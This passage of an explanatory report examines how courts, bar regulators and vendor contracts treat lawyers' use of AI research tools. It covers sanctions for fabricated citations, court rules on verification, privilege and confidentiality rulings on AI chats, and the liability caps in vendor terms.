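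On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority and to say who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how he had checked the citations. Howe answered on time and admitted the errors. A member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and Howe had then worked on it for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, and he was not familiar with it. He had never faced discipline in a 40-year career.

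*Farris* is better evidence of a CoCounsel error than *Hill*, because Howe conceded that AI had produced the false quotations, while nobody established the source in *Hill*. Every disputed authority was real, so looking up the citations would not have revealed a problem, and Howe needed to open *Washington* and read how it ended.

The court said lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can introduce mistakes, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues in support. Lawyers must also verify the citations and propositions they put before a court, under duties of competence and candour that apply "no matter the tools attorneys use". Citing real cases did not excuse Howe, because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading. Leaving staff to supervise the AI-generated work also fell short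 of what the court expected of the lawyer responsible for the case.

On April 3 the court refused to pay Howe for any of his time on the appeal and removed him from the case. It sent its opinion to the circuit's chief judge for possible disciplinary proceedings, and also to the federal trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association's disciplinary clerk. The judges did not fine him, and they gave him credit for his candour. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

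### Do the opinion and the judgment conflict?

A lawyer's duties on court filings don't change with the tool. The ABA committee's passage about checking less comes from its discussion of competence, which covers everything a lawyer does for a client. Opinion 512 deals with candour to the court separately, and there it requires lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before filing it and to correct errors such as misstatements of law. The Sixth Circuit evidently saw no conflict, because it cited Opinion 512 on the risks of AI without criticising it.

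Howe would have failed under the ABA's approach too. The passage favours lawyers whose experience gives them good reason to rely on a tool, and he was using an unfamiliar product in this way for the first time. The court's case therefore did not involve a lawyer who had tested CoCounsel for a year and found it reliable. The court's language would still cover that lawyer, since the duty to verify has no exception for experience.

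The table sets the two side by side for four kinds of work.

| Work | Opinion 512 | *Farris* |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for an argument | Little checking | Does not apply until an idea goes into a filing |
| Summaries of many contracts | Testing a sample may be enough | Does not apply |
| Research memo for a client | Perhaps less checking with a familiar legal tool | Duty to know the tool's limits, but no ruling on how much to check |
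| Brief filed in court | Review of the output, including every citation | Verification of every citation and proposition |

The third row is the difficult one. A client who decides not to sue because of a misread case may lose as much as one whose lawyer files a bad brief, and no judge or opponent will read the memo and spot the mistake. Opinion 512 can be read as allowing less checking here if the memo came from CoCounsel. *Farris* doesn't forbid that, but given its warning about trusted providers, the product's name is a poor reason for checking less.

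Mississippi's version is more likely to mislead. Its committee answered four questions, on confidentiality, verification, fees and telling clients about AI. None concerned candour, so the opinion repeats the ABA's passage on legal tools without the part on court filings that limits it. It mentions that courts have sanctioned lawyers for relying on fictional authorities, but a lawyer could read it all without learning that a brief needs fuller checking than other work. In winter 2026, the Mississippi Bar's magazine supplied some of what was missing. It listed candour among the rules that apply to AI, and told lawyers to supervise "an AI-integrated research tool" and a general language model alike.

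### Courts that ignore the kind of tool

The Fifth Circuit hears federal appeals from Mississippi, Texas and Louisiana. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, its Chief Judge, Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a reply brief. The court had listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. It concluded that Hersh had used AI to draft most or all of the brief and had not checked the result.

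Some of the errors concerned the lawsuit itself. The brief attributed statements to the other side that it had not made, and claimed that nobody had served a formal request for sanctions when one of the defendants had. Checking every cited case on Westlaw would not have caught either error. A lawyer has to check statements about the record against the record itself.

The Fifth Circuit published a proposed rule that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments and dropped the proposal, largely because lawyers already have a duty to file accurate documents. Later, in *Fletcher*, it relied on an appellate rule that allows discipline for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" and on its inherent power to punish abuse of the court process. Neither power depends on whether a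 lawyer used software to write the brief, or on which software they used.

Florida reached a similar result by writing a new rule. Several of its local courts had issued differing orders on AI. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) required filers to certify that they had independently verified all facts, authorities and citations. The Fifteenth also required them to name the tool they had used.

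In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), replaced this patchwork. Since June 15, anyone who signs a court filing in the state, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, the court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require people to disclose their use of AI.

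Signers vouch that a document has good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly trusted a fake citation from a legal product has therefore still made a false representation, although the court may take the honest mistake into account when setting a penalty.

The rule may also be narrower than it looks. A brief could give the right name, volume and page for *Washington* but report the opposite of what the court decided, and it is open to argument whether the case would then be "accurately cited". If the rule doesn't cover this error, a court would have to rely on the older requirement of good grounds. The new clause also doesn't cover facts, which the Eighteenth Circuit's certification had included.

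A single rule is simpler for lawyers who file across the state, and it targets the error instead of the software. But Florida gave up useful information, since filings in which lawyers named their tools would have shown how often they use each one.

### Courts that mention it

In England, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) singled out freely available tools such as ChatGPT in the High Court's June judgment in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, writing that they "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". One of the two cases before the court involved a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister had cited a decision called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The citation number given for it belongs to a case about a charity's business rates.

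The sentence soon became outdated as a description of ChatGPT. The following month, Vals AI tested a paid version with web search and found it as accurate as three legal research products. Sharp was also contrasting free tools with other tools, not general tools with legal ones.

The duty she set out is much broader than her remark about ChatGPT. Anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work. Those sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who relies on a colleague's AI research has the same duty, as does one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search.

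Sharp expressly included advice to clients, so an English solicitor has to check the cases in a research memo even if the memo is never used in court. *Farris* left that question open.

Her list of sources raises the question of whether a lawyer who reads an AI summary of a judgment in a product such as Lexis+ with Protégé has consulted a reputable publisher's database. The sensible answer is no. The database is authoritative because it holds the judgment, and the summary is the sort of AI output that the lawyer is supposed to check. A Lexis subscriber can check it against the judgment in the same window with one more click, which is convenient but does not reduce the duty to do so.

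New South Wales has gone furthest in writing the distinction into a rule. Its Supreme Court's practice note *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (SC Gen 23, 2025) puts both kinds of tool under one definition. Its examples include ChatGPT and Claude, along with "more bespoke programs" such as Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel Core.

A lawyer who uses any of these to prepare written submissions must state in the document that they have verified that each authority cited exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The lawyer can't do this verification solely with another generative AI tool. The court added "solely" in January 2025 (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2025), so a lawyer may use AI to help check citations but can't rely on it alone. This limit is about right, given how many misgrounded citations the best models missed in Verma's tests.

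The practice note exempts dedicated legal research software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments, and books or articles written for lawyers. A lawyer who types a query into Westlaw and reads the list of cases it returns is outside the rule, even if AI ranked the list.

It is less clear whether the exception applies when the same product also writes an answer, but the better reading is that it covers only the search. For Google and other search engines, the exception expressly excludes tools that produce "an apparently personalised textual answer". It has no such wording for legal research software, so a lawyer could argue that CoCounsel is entirely exempt. But the court names CoCounsel among its examples of generative AI, which would make little sense if the exception covered everything CoCounsel does.

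On this reading, the rule depends mostly on what a tool is used for rather than which product it is, which suits tools that do several things. It works less well when a connector links a general-purpose assistant to a legal database. Claude can now search CourtListener's collection of judgments much as a legal product searches its own, but Claude is not "dedicated legal research software". The rule could therefore treat two lawyers differently even if they ran the same search and got the same list of cases.

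The Supreme Court's practice note may change. Chief Justice Andrew Bell (2025) invited lawyers to comment on it that November, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's list of Australian court rules, lists it as still under review on June 9, 2026. Any revision will also apply in the Local Court of New South Wales, whose *Practice Note* has applied the same rules since January 2026 and adopts future amendments automatically.

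The type of product makes no difference when lawyers prepare written evidence. Lawyers in New South Wales must not use generative AI to write the content of affidavits or witness statements, which should contain a person's own knowledge. *'Not a substitute'* (Neilson, 2024) reports that when some lawyers objected, Bell answered that the ban covers both open and closed models. A more accurate tool would still be banned, because the court wants the witness's own words.

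Other Australian courts have kept adding rules. In May 2026, Victoria's Supreme Court warned that lawyers who cite unverified AI output could face sanctions (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*). In October, Tasmania's Supreme Court added the threat of disciplinary proceedings and orders to pay costs personally (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use*). Queensland's approach was closer to Florida's, with a practice direction titled "Accuracy of References in Submissions".

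### When the choice of tool affects the penalty

A lawyer's choice of tool can still matter once a court has found a breach, because judges ask how the mistake happened. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the court accepted that a lawyer had relied on Bloomberg in good faith and imposed no sanction. A court seems less likely to be as lenient with a lawyer who had asked a free chatbot. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that ignorance of AI's risks is no longer an excuse, if it ever was, and Howe's unfamiliarity with CoCounsel did not excuse him either.

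In English law, the most serious consequences depend on the lawyer's state of mind. Sharp explained that contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. A lawyer who sincerely trusted a legal publisher's product should therefore be safe from contempt, but the court can still order them to pay the costs they caused and will probably refer them to their regulator.

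A lawyer's honesty about the tool matters more than the tool's reputation. Hersh first told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and did not mention AI until the court asked her directly. When the court pressed her for names, she listed free case collections such as CourtListener alongside Casetext and vLex, both of which the court classed as generative AI products. Elrod found that if those products had written the false quotations, it was misleading to describe the products as free online case repositories. She added that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

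## Is client information safer in a legal tool?

A legal tool protects client information better than ChatGPT or Claude only if its contract offers stronger protection. Consumer accounts for general assistants usually let the provider train on what people type unless they opt out, while business accounts for the same assistants usually don't. In February 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan let prosecutors read documents that a defendant had made with Claude, partly because of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy. Other courts have protected litigants' chats with AI, but the rulings so far don't settle what happens when a lawyer puts a client's secrets into a business account or a legal product.

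### What can happen to the text

Text typed into an online assistant normally goes to the provider's computers, where it can stay for years. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) lists a five-year retention period for consumer chats that users have allowed the company to use for training.

Anthropic may also process consumer chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. A defence lawyer who pastes in a client's threatening messages could plausibly trigger such a flag.

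Training is harder to undo than storage, because deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A model will probably not repeat a detail that appeared only once in its training data, but the lawyer has no way to check.

Text entered into one tool can also reach other companies. If a lawyer uses Claude to query CoCounsel through a connector, Anthropic and Thomson Reuters both receive some of the request, under separate terms. Even without a connector, text entered into CoCounsel or Harvey may reach another company, because both products use models that other companies developed. A firm needs to know whether those companies receive its text and what they may keep.

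Finally, a court can order a provider to hand over text. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT logs. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that the judge thought anonymising the logs and restricting who could see them dealt with the privacy concerns. Those measures may not be enough for a law firm's client, because a prompt describing an unusual merger can identify the company without naming it.

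The same judge refused to make the New York Times produce its own AI logs. They weren't relevant to the main issue, and checking more than 80,000 entries for privileged material would have cost about $1 million.

### One assistant, two sets of terms

Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms cover Team, Enterprise and the developer platform. Pro and Max are paid plans, so a lawyer who pays for Claude may still be on consumer terms.

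Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user opted in. Wheeler reports that in autumn 2025 the company switched to training on them unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) describes a pop-up window in which existing users had until October 8 to choose. A lawyer who clicked through the window without reading it should check the setting.

ChatGPT's consumer and business plans differ in a similar way. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* reports that ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, like Claude's commercial plans, exclude customers' data from training by default and offer confidentiality in the contract. Opting out of training on a consumer account gives less protection, because the provider can still disclose chats to the authorities or in response to legal process.

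For a legal research tool, the terms that matter are in the firm's own subscription contract. The last column of the table lists what to look for in it.

| | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Claude Team and Enterprise | Legal research tool: what to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed unless the user opts out | Excluded by default | A ban that also binds any outside model company |
| Storage | Five years if the user allows training | Depends on the contract | A time limit and a right to deletion, including backups |
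| Review | Possible for flagged chats and feedback, even after an opt-out | Depends on the contract | Who may read prompts, and for what reasons |
| Disclosure | Allowed to authorities and in legal disputes | Depends on the contract | Notice to the firm before the provider hands anything over |

A business contract may not fully protect client information. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* warns that business versions may also have terms allowing disclosure to regulators and other third parties.

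The safety of client information depends more on the lawyer's account than on the product's name. Two lawyers could give the same settlement letter to the same Claude model, one through a personal Pro account and the other through the firm's Enterprise account, and only the second would be covered by commercial terms. A CoCounsel subscriber who uses the connector from a personal Claude account can also be on consumer terms, because Anthropic's terms cover any file uploaded to Claude itself.

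### When the client has to agree

The ABA's Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information relating to a client's case without the client's informed consent, unless the disclosure is impliedly authorised to carry out the work or falls within a listed exception. This duty of confidentiality is much broader than privilege, and covers what a lawyer learns from witnesses, documents and public records as well as from the client.

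Opinion 512 applies that duty to what lawyers type into AI tools. According to 2Civility, a website run by the Illinois Supreme Court's commission on professionalism, lawyers must first assess whether other people inside or outside the firm could access the information. The duty also covers former and prospective clients.

The opinion has a stricter rule for "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into one. The Bar Examiner's *Generative artificial intelligence tools* explains that the ABA committee saw a risk of improper disclosure even when only one firm's lawyers use the tool. For example, a firm might act for two companies that later bid for the same business. If its tool had learned the first company's top price from old drafts, that figure could influence advice to the second.

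A lawyer may need a client's consent to use a legal product that learns from the firm's files, but may not need it to use ChatGPT or Claude under a contract that bans training on those files. The lawyer still has to assess the other risks, such as who can open stored chats.

A standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough for informed consent. The client needs to understand what information will go into the tool, who might see it, and what the alternatives are. A lawyer who hasn't read the tool's terms will find that hard to explain.

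### *United States v. Heppner*

A breach of confidentiality can lead to discipline, but two further protections determine whether the other side gets to see the material. Privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client from being used as evidence. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, such as a lawyer's notes on strategy.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff considered both. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and hiring lawyers, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed that the documents were protected because they included information from counsel, because he had made them in order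 to talk to counsel, and because he had later shared them with counsel.

Rakoff rejected the privilege claim on three grounds. The first was that Claude is not a lawyer, so the documents did not record communications between a client and a lawyer. He said this was enough to decide the point.

His second ground was that the chats weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The policy also allowed the company to disclose personal data in connection with a lawsuit, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected the chats to stay confidential.

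The disclosure terms support this conclusion better than the training terms do. Rakoff cited the February 2025 policy. According to Wheeler, Anthropic at that time trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in, and Rakoff's opinion doesn't mention whether Heppner had opted in.

The third ground, which Rakoff called a closer call, was that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. His lawyers said he had used it to prepare for talking to them, but conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted Claude's disclaimer that it can't give any. If the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Courts have sometimes extended privilege to accountants and other professionals who help a lawyer advise a client.

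The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time, even though they influenced it later. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier decision by a magistrate judge in the same district that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. He thought the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

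### *Warner v. Gilbarco*

On February 10, the day Rakoff first announced his decision in court, a federal court in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT from disclosure. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied their request.

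The defendants had asked too late, 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. Patti reasoned that even a timely request would have failed because the federal rule for civil cases protects material a party prepares for litigation, and a person without a lawyer can rely on it. He also thought the information was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the burden of producing it.

Patti held that using ChatGPT did not waive work-product protection. Disclosing work product usually waives the protection only if the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, whereas telling almost any outsider can destroy privilege. Patti wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", even if they may have administrators in the background.

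*Warner* and *Heppner* conflict less than their results suggest. Patti did not rule on attorney-client privilege, and Warner had no lawyer to direct her. But the judges disagree about whose thinking the work-product doctrine protects. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's rejection of Heppner's work-product claim surprising.

### Should a privacy policy decide confidentiality?

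In the Lawfare article *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree that Heppner should have lost. They compare the chats to Google searches or a talk with a well-informed friend, neither of which becomes privileged when the person later tells a lawyer about it. They think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude wasn't a lawyer and that counsel hadn't directed the work.

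Curl and Kshirsagar object to Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy. Lawyers and clients already keep privileged documents with cloud services such as Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, which have similar terms. The ABA lets lawyers use such services if they take reasonable steps to protect the information. Curl and Kshirsagar also cite a 2024 decision by the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Rakoff, that Google's terms of service did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in emails. They would ask what the person did and why, including whether that person took reasonable steps to keep the material confidential.

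Cost is part of their objection. A client who doesn't speak English can pay an interpreter $50 to $150 an hour and keep the privilege, but might lose it by using a cheap AI translator. This example goes further than Rakoff's decision, since Heppner was not using Claude to translate messages to his lawyers. The worry is still fair, because under the footnote on waiver, sharing privileged information with Claude is like sharing it with any outsider.

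The strongest reply is that a chatbot does more than store a document. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the privilege ruling by arguing that users are in effect talking to someone. That helps explain Rakoff's first ground, but it is a weaker reason to deny confidentiality, because a business version of Claude answers questions just as the consumer version does, and its contract may require the provider to keep those questions confidential.

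### Later rulings

Courts in Colorado, Texas and New York have since sided with the person using AI.

| Case, 2026 | Who used AI | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, February | Defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Claude | No privilege or work product |
| *Warner*, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | ChatGPT | Work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not disclosed | Work product, but he had to name the tool |
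| *Tate v. Legacy*, June | Non-lawyer on the side of a company with lawyers | ChatGPT | Work product, except for some pages |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June | Defendant without a lawyer | ChatGPT | Court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the whole account |

*Tate* matters most for law firms because the company had lawyers. The judge reviewed the chats privately before ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Texas's rule protects material prepared "by or for a party", so it didn't matter that a non-lawyer had written the prompts. The ruling is a short entry in the court's records, which limits its weight elsewhere.

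Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, call *Heppner* the outlier and say that all four civil decisions distinguish it because Heppner acted independently of his lawyers. That isn't true of *Warner*, which Patti decided a week before Rakoff published his opinion and which doesn't mention *Heppner*. The wording of the civil rules better explains the different results, but it gives little help to a criminal defendant in Manhattan.

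### The other side's confidential documents

A firm also holds documents from opponents, often under a protective order that restricts who may see them. Work-product protection for a litigant's prompts doesn't entitle the litigant to put these documents into an AI tool. Judges have limited such use in different ways.

*Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (Berman, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the *Warner* court banned uploading confidential documents to "any AI platform". On its face, the ban covers CoCounsel as well as ChatGPT. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that the *Jeffries* court barred "open-loop" AI tools, but not secure "closed-loop" ones, for all material exchanged in the case. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells AI tools for reviewing such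 material.

The most precise test comes from the Colorado case *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell allowed confidential documents to go into an AI tool only if the contract prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model, and from disclosing them to anyone else unless that is essential to delivering the service. The contract must also give the user a right to have the documents deleted, and the user must keep written proof of these terms.

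The employer's lawyers had proposed a clause that listed Harvey alongside ChatGPT and Claude. Dominguez Braswell's version applies to any AI platform and makes no exception for legal products. She acknowledged that it would rule out most cheap or free tools, and that people without lawyers might be unable to afford an account that qualified. Read literally, her version might also rule out a business account whose contract lets the provider disclose data in response to a subpoena.

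A business account doesn't guarantee compliance either. Alan Tillman, defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, kept the company's confidential files in a folder on his hard drive. He then gave Codex, an OpenAI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to that folder. His account was at least at the Business level, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

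The protective order said that before anyone submitted such files to an AI tool, they had to certify in writing that the tool was secure, that unauthorised people couldn't see the files, and that the files could be deleted. Tillman argued that he hadn't uploaded anything. On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's costs for part of the dispute.

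Tillman had also said that he could delete his own copies but couldn't vouch for the provider's storage and backups. Many law firms would have the same problem unless their contract covered backups. Wieland's reasoning could apply to legal workspaces that read a firm's files, since a lawyer may connect a whole folder without choosing each document.

### What remains open for lawyers

*Heppner* does not mean that using AI automatically waives privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied ordinary principles that don't depend on the technology. His reasons for denying work-product protection wouldn't apply to a lawyer who asks Claude or CoCounsel to test an argument, because the lawyer prepares the material and it reflects the lawyer's strategy.

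A December 2025 ruling in *Concord v. Anthropic* gives some direct support for protecting lawyers' prompts. According to *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026), the court treated prompts and settings used in an investigation as opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking and gets the strongest protection.

The protection can fail when an expert witness relies on the results. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal ruling that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reviewed were part of the basis for her opinions. Her side had to disclose them but had not kept a complete record. Firms therefore need to save some prompts, even though storing fewer would reduce the risk of a leak.

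Privilege protection is less certain than work-product protection. If a lawyer pastes a client's privileged email into an AI tool to summarise it, the issue is whether giving it to the provider waives the privilege. An opponent could cite Rakoff's footnote to argue that any outside company counts as a third party. The better answer is that a provider bound to secrecy is like the cloud services lawyers already use, but none of the rulings in the table decides this for a business account or a legal product. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* predicts that confidentiality will be harder to prove for someone on default consumer settings than for someone with a business contract, and notes that federal appeals courts have not yet addressed the issue.

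The client's own account is a separate risk. Even if a firm uses only tools with strong contracts, it can still face a waiver argument if a client pastes the firm's advice into a free chatbot to have it explained. Lawyers should warn clients about this at the start of a case. If a client's use of AI would help, the lawyer should direct it in writing and choose the account, since Rakoff left open whether counsel's direction would have changed the result.

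## Who is accountable when the tool is wrong?

Lawyers and their clients bear most of the loss from a wrong citation, whichever tool produced it. Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and OpenAI all disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of AI answers, and their contracts limit what a customer can recover, usually to a year's fees. Unlike most chatbot developers, legal vendors maintain the cases and statutes behind their answers. But no known ruling has made either kind of provider pay for a wrong legal answer.

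### From the client to the insurer

Suppose a law firm pays $6,000 a year for a legal research tool. The tool misreports a decision about a filing deadline, nobody at the firm reads the decision, and a client loses the right to bring a claim worth $400,000.

The client hired the firm, not the vendor, so would normally sue the firm for negligence. To recover the full amount, the client has to prove that a competent lawyer would have caught the mistake and that the lost claim would have succeeded. Some losses are also hard to measure in money. In *Farris*, for example, a lawyer filed false quotations from CoCounsel, and the client's appeal had to start again with new counsel, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026).

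Lawyers' professional liability insurance generally covers negligence claims by clients. On a $400,000 claim, a firm whose policy had a $25,000 deductible would pay that much and the insurer would pay the other $375,000. Policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, so a lawyer fined by a court over fake citations will probably pay personally.

Whether an insurance policy covers AI errors, and whether it treats CoCounsel differently from ChatGPT, depends on its wording. If coverage depends only on whether the lawyer was negligent, there is no reason to distinguish the two tools. A broad exclusion for AI could hurt users of legal tools more than they expect, because Westlaw and Lexis now have AI built in. Firms should ask their insurer about this in writing before a claim arises.

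An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the law firm's rights against the vendor. Those rights depend on the contract, in which the vendor promises much less than it does in its advertising.

### What the vendors advertise

LLRX reproduces several early claims that the Stanford researchers collected. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" in 2024. Thomson Reuters said in 2023 that it could "avoid" hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and building in checks. Casetext, which sold CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, said the tool "does not make up facts".

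LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim covers only linked citations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in that narrow sense, but another judge wrote the opinion. LexisNexis later confirmed this limit and said that its promise was "not perfection".

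Thomson Reuters now calls its products "fiduciary-grade". A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Colbert, of Thomson Reuters, uses the phrase for a design standard that calls for authoritative content, privacy safeguards, expert review and answers that a user can verify. The company does not take on a fiduciary's legal duty by using the phrase, and Colbert tells lawyers that "you are still the one responsible" for work done with AI.

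Some advertising compares products directly. In *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, Ju calls a comparison of CoCounsel with its rivals "objective", although Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel, published it. In that comparison, Thomson Reuters says ChatGPT cannot access proprietary legal databases. This is true of ChatGPT on its own, but the company has previewed a connector that brings CoCounsel into ChatGPT.

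### What the contracts promise

The table compares four sets of terms. For Thomson Reuters, it uses version 5.0 of the US general terms. The company's contract page shows an update on September 1, 2026, so a firm should check which version governs its subscription.

| Terms | Accuracy | Most a customer can usually recover | Protection if a third party sues over intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
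| Thomson Reuters (2023), general terms | "As is", with no promise that the service is free of errors | Fees for the service over the previous 12 months | Yes, except for parts that outside providers supply |
| LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) | "As is"; users must verify AI output | Direct losses, up to 12 months' fees | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for personal accounts | "As is"; users must evaluate output | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
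| OpenAI services agreement for US government customers, April 2026 | Customer alone must judge accuracy | Payments over the previous 12 months | Yes |

In the missed-deadline example, a cap of $6,000 would cover 1.5% of the client's loss. A lawyer who made the same mistake with a $20-a-month personal ChatGPT account would face a cap of $240. Vendors of legal tools therefore risk slightly more money, but only because their tools cost more.

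A lawyer is unlikely to recover even the capped amount for a wrong answer. LexisNexis separately disclaims liability for any loss from errors or omissions, and Thomson Reuters has a similar clause. The cap matters mainly if a court refuses to enforce these disclaimers. Thomson Reuters also excludes liability for penalties imposed by a governmental authority, probably including court fines, and LexisNexis excludes liability for lawyers' fees.

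The Thomson Reuters cap does not apply to fraud or reckless disregard for others' rights, and OpenAI's government agreement makes an exception for gross negligence. A customer would need evidence of much more than a hallucination to use either exception.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* say that nobody should rely on factual statements in Claude's output without checking them independently, and require the customer to pass this warning on to its users. A firm that buys Claude for its lawyers has therefore agreed to warn them not to rely on Claude's citations without checking them.

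Thomson Reuters warrants that its online services will materially match their documentation, which includes user guides that describe what a product can do. If a guide said that CoCounsel never cites a nonexistent case, a fabricated citation might breach this warranty. But the customer's only remedy would be free repair or replacement of the service, which would not help a client whose claim had expired.

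Advertisements and sales talk are even harder to rely on. Under the Thomson Reuters terms, each side agrees that it did not rely on any statement outside the contract. Terms like these would make it hard for a customer to sue over a sales representative's assurance that CoCounsel can't hallucinate, such as the one alleged in *Hill v. Workday*, unless the customer could prove fraud.

### Who pays if the client sues the vendor?

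An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Vendors' indemnities mostly deal with intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, protect ChatGPT Enterprise customers if someone claims that the output infringes copyright or a similar right, with several exceptions. OpenAI might have to pay if ChatGPT copied a passage from a treatise into a memo and the publisher sued, but the indemnity would not apply if a client sued because ChatGPT had invented a case.

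The Thomson Reuters terms also require a customer to indemnify the company for losses from claims by anyone who received the benefit of its services through that customer. If the client in the example sued Thomson Reuters directly, the company could demand that the law firm pay its costs. The cap on damages does not limit this obligation. The firm's insurance might not cover it, since policies often exclude liabilities that a firm takes on by contract.

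OpenAI's terms for personal accounts impose a similar duty on businesses and organisations. A law firm that lets its lawyers use these accounts could owe OpenAI money after a client's lawsuit, even though the firm never negotiated a contract.

The company that built the underlying model is even harder to hold liable. The Thomson Reuters liability cap also protects its third-party providers, which should include the companies whose models CoCounsel uses. The law firm may also have no contract with those companies to sue under.

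Buying one legal product through another adds another set of terms. The *AI and Legal Disclaimer* from Luminance, which sells AI for legal work, has one notice for Luminance's own system and additional terms for using LexisNexis's Protégé through it. A lawyer who gets a wrong answer may first have to work out which company's system produced it.

Larger firms may be able to negotiate better terms. Under Thomson Reuters' general terms, a customer's order document takes priority, so a firm with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher cap in that document. OpenAI's agreement for government customers also gives priority to the order form. A solo lawyer will probably have to accept the standard terms.

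### Do the terms let lawyers use the tools for legal advice?

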